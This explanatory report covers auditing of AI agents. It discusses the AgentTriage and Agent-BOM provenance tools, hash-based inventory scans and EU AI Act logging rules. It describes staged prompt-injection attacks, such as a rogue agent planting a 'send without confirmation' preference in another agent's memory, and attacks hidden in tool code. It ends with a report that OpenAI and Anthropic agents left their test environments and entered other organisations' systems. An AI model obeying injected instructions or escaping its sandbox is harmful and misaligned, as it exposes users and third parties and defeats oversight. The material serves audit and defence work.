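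Only 30 of the 120 cases involved a forbidden action that the agent attempted or completed, so the headline figure overstates the evidence about real violations. Picking the last completed operation can also miss an earlier violation. If the office assistant emailed the ledger to a stranger and then converted a spreadsheet, AgentTriage would diagnose the conversion rather than the email. An auditor should check the earlier operations separately.

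### An inventory connected to the run

Software companies often keep a *bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. Agent-BOM, the system that Li and colleagues built, extends this idea to what an agent does with its components. It represents an agent system as a graph:

$$B_S = (A, V, E, \alpha)$$

$A$ is the set of agents and $V$ the set of nodes. Some nodes are lasting components, such as models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. Others belong to a particular run, such as an incoming message, a goal, a decision or an action. The links $E$ show, for example, that an action used a tool or that an agent saved something to memory. The function $\alpha$ attaches security details, such as where an item came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

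An audit rule specifies where to start, what to trace backward, what to trace forward and which conditions make the path a violation. For Harlow's complaint, the auditor could start at the call to `send_email`, trace back to the message that supplied the address, and trace forward to what the mail server accepted. If the address had been in the assistant's memory for weeks, the auditor could also follow the graph back to the session that saved it.

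Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM with a plugin for OpenClaw, a local agent, running on GPT-5. They staged four attacks that together covered all ten entries in OWASP's list of agent risks. In one, a rogue agent told a second agent to send emails without asking the user. The second agent saved this in memory as the user's preference and later sent an email without confirmation. Agent-BOM traced the email back through the saved preference to the rogue agent's prompt. The researchers report similar success with the other three attacks.

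These are demonstrations. Li and colleagues wrote the rules and chose the attacks, and they report no error rates, including how often the rules would flag harmless runs. The graph includes the model's goals and reasoning, which are weaker evidence than a call identifier because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its action. AgentTriage leaves more gaps, but its links are easier to defend. Agent-BOM is more useful for suggesting where to look, especially when an attack spans several sessions.

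### When an inventory goes out of date

An inventory describes an agent at one moment. Later, a supplier might add a tool or rewrite a description that the model reads, or an administrator might give a service account more access. These changes don't alter the office assistant's own code, so a firm that reviews the assistant only when its code changes would miss them.

A repeated scan rebuilds the inventory and compares it with the previous one. A simple way to do this is to store a *hash* of each item, a short fingerprint that changes when the item does. Ying and colleagues tie the evidence from each test run to hashes of the prompt, policy, code, model and software image, so an auditor can tell which version produced it. For the office assistant, the comparison could work like this:

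| Change | Would a repeated scan find it? |
|---|---|
| A supplier's server offers a new tool | Yes, by comparing lists of tools |
| The supplier rewrites a tool's description | Yes, by comparing hashes of the text |
| `query_accounts` gains permission to change the ledger | Only if the scan also reads the database's permissions |
| The supplier changes a tool's code but not its description | No, unless the firm can inspect the code or notices a different effect |

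A hash shows that an item has changed but not whether the change is dangerous, so someone still has to read the difference. A weekly scan can also miss a description that changes on Monday and changes back on Thursday. Scanning at the start of each session would catch more of these changes, and storing the inventory's version with every action would let the auditor see which tools the assistant had at the time.

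Fu and colleagues tested a more thorough scan, in which a language model read the code of tools and skills before each task and repaired anything suspicious. In OpenCode, the success rate of attacks hidden in tool code fell from 100% to zero with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and to 1.5% with GLM-5.2. The scan didn't help against text planted in tool results.

Stein's proposal for governments to monitor public tools is also a form of repeated scanning, but the wholesale firm couldn't use it to find out what its own assistant can do.

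### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require *high-risk* systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate (Article 12). The provider and the organisation using the system will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may over-trust it, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

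Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Developers of other systems have to work out what their logs need. If an agent sends email, it is hard to see how its log could help anyone identify risks without recording each message's recipient and text.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product safety law, including medical devices.

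The office assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then, because chasing a company's unpaid invoice isn't one of the listed uses. If the firm also used it to judge whether private customers deserved credit, the duties would probably apply.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

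That summer, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's reached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that by early September the Commission had asked some unnamed developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

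In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission's questions to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

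Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. A log of the agent's own calls might not show this, because some of the evidence would be on the systems the agent entered.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.
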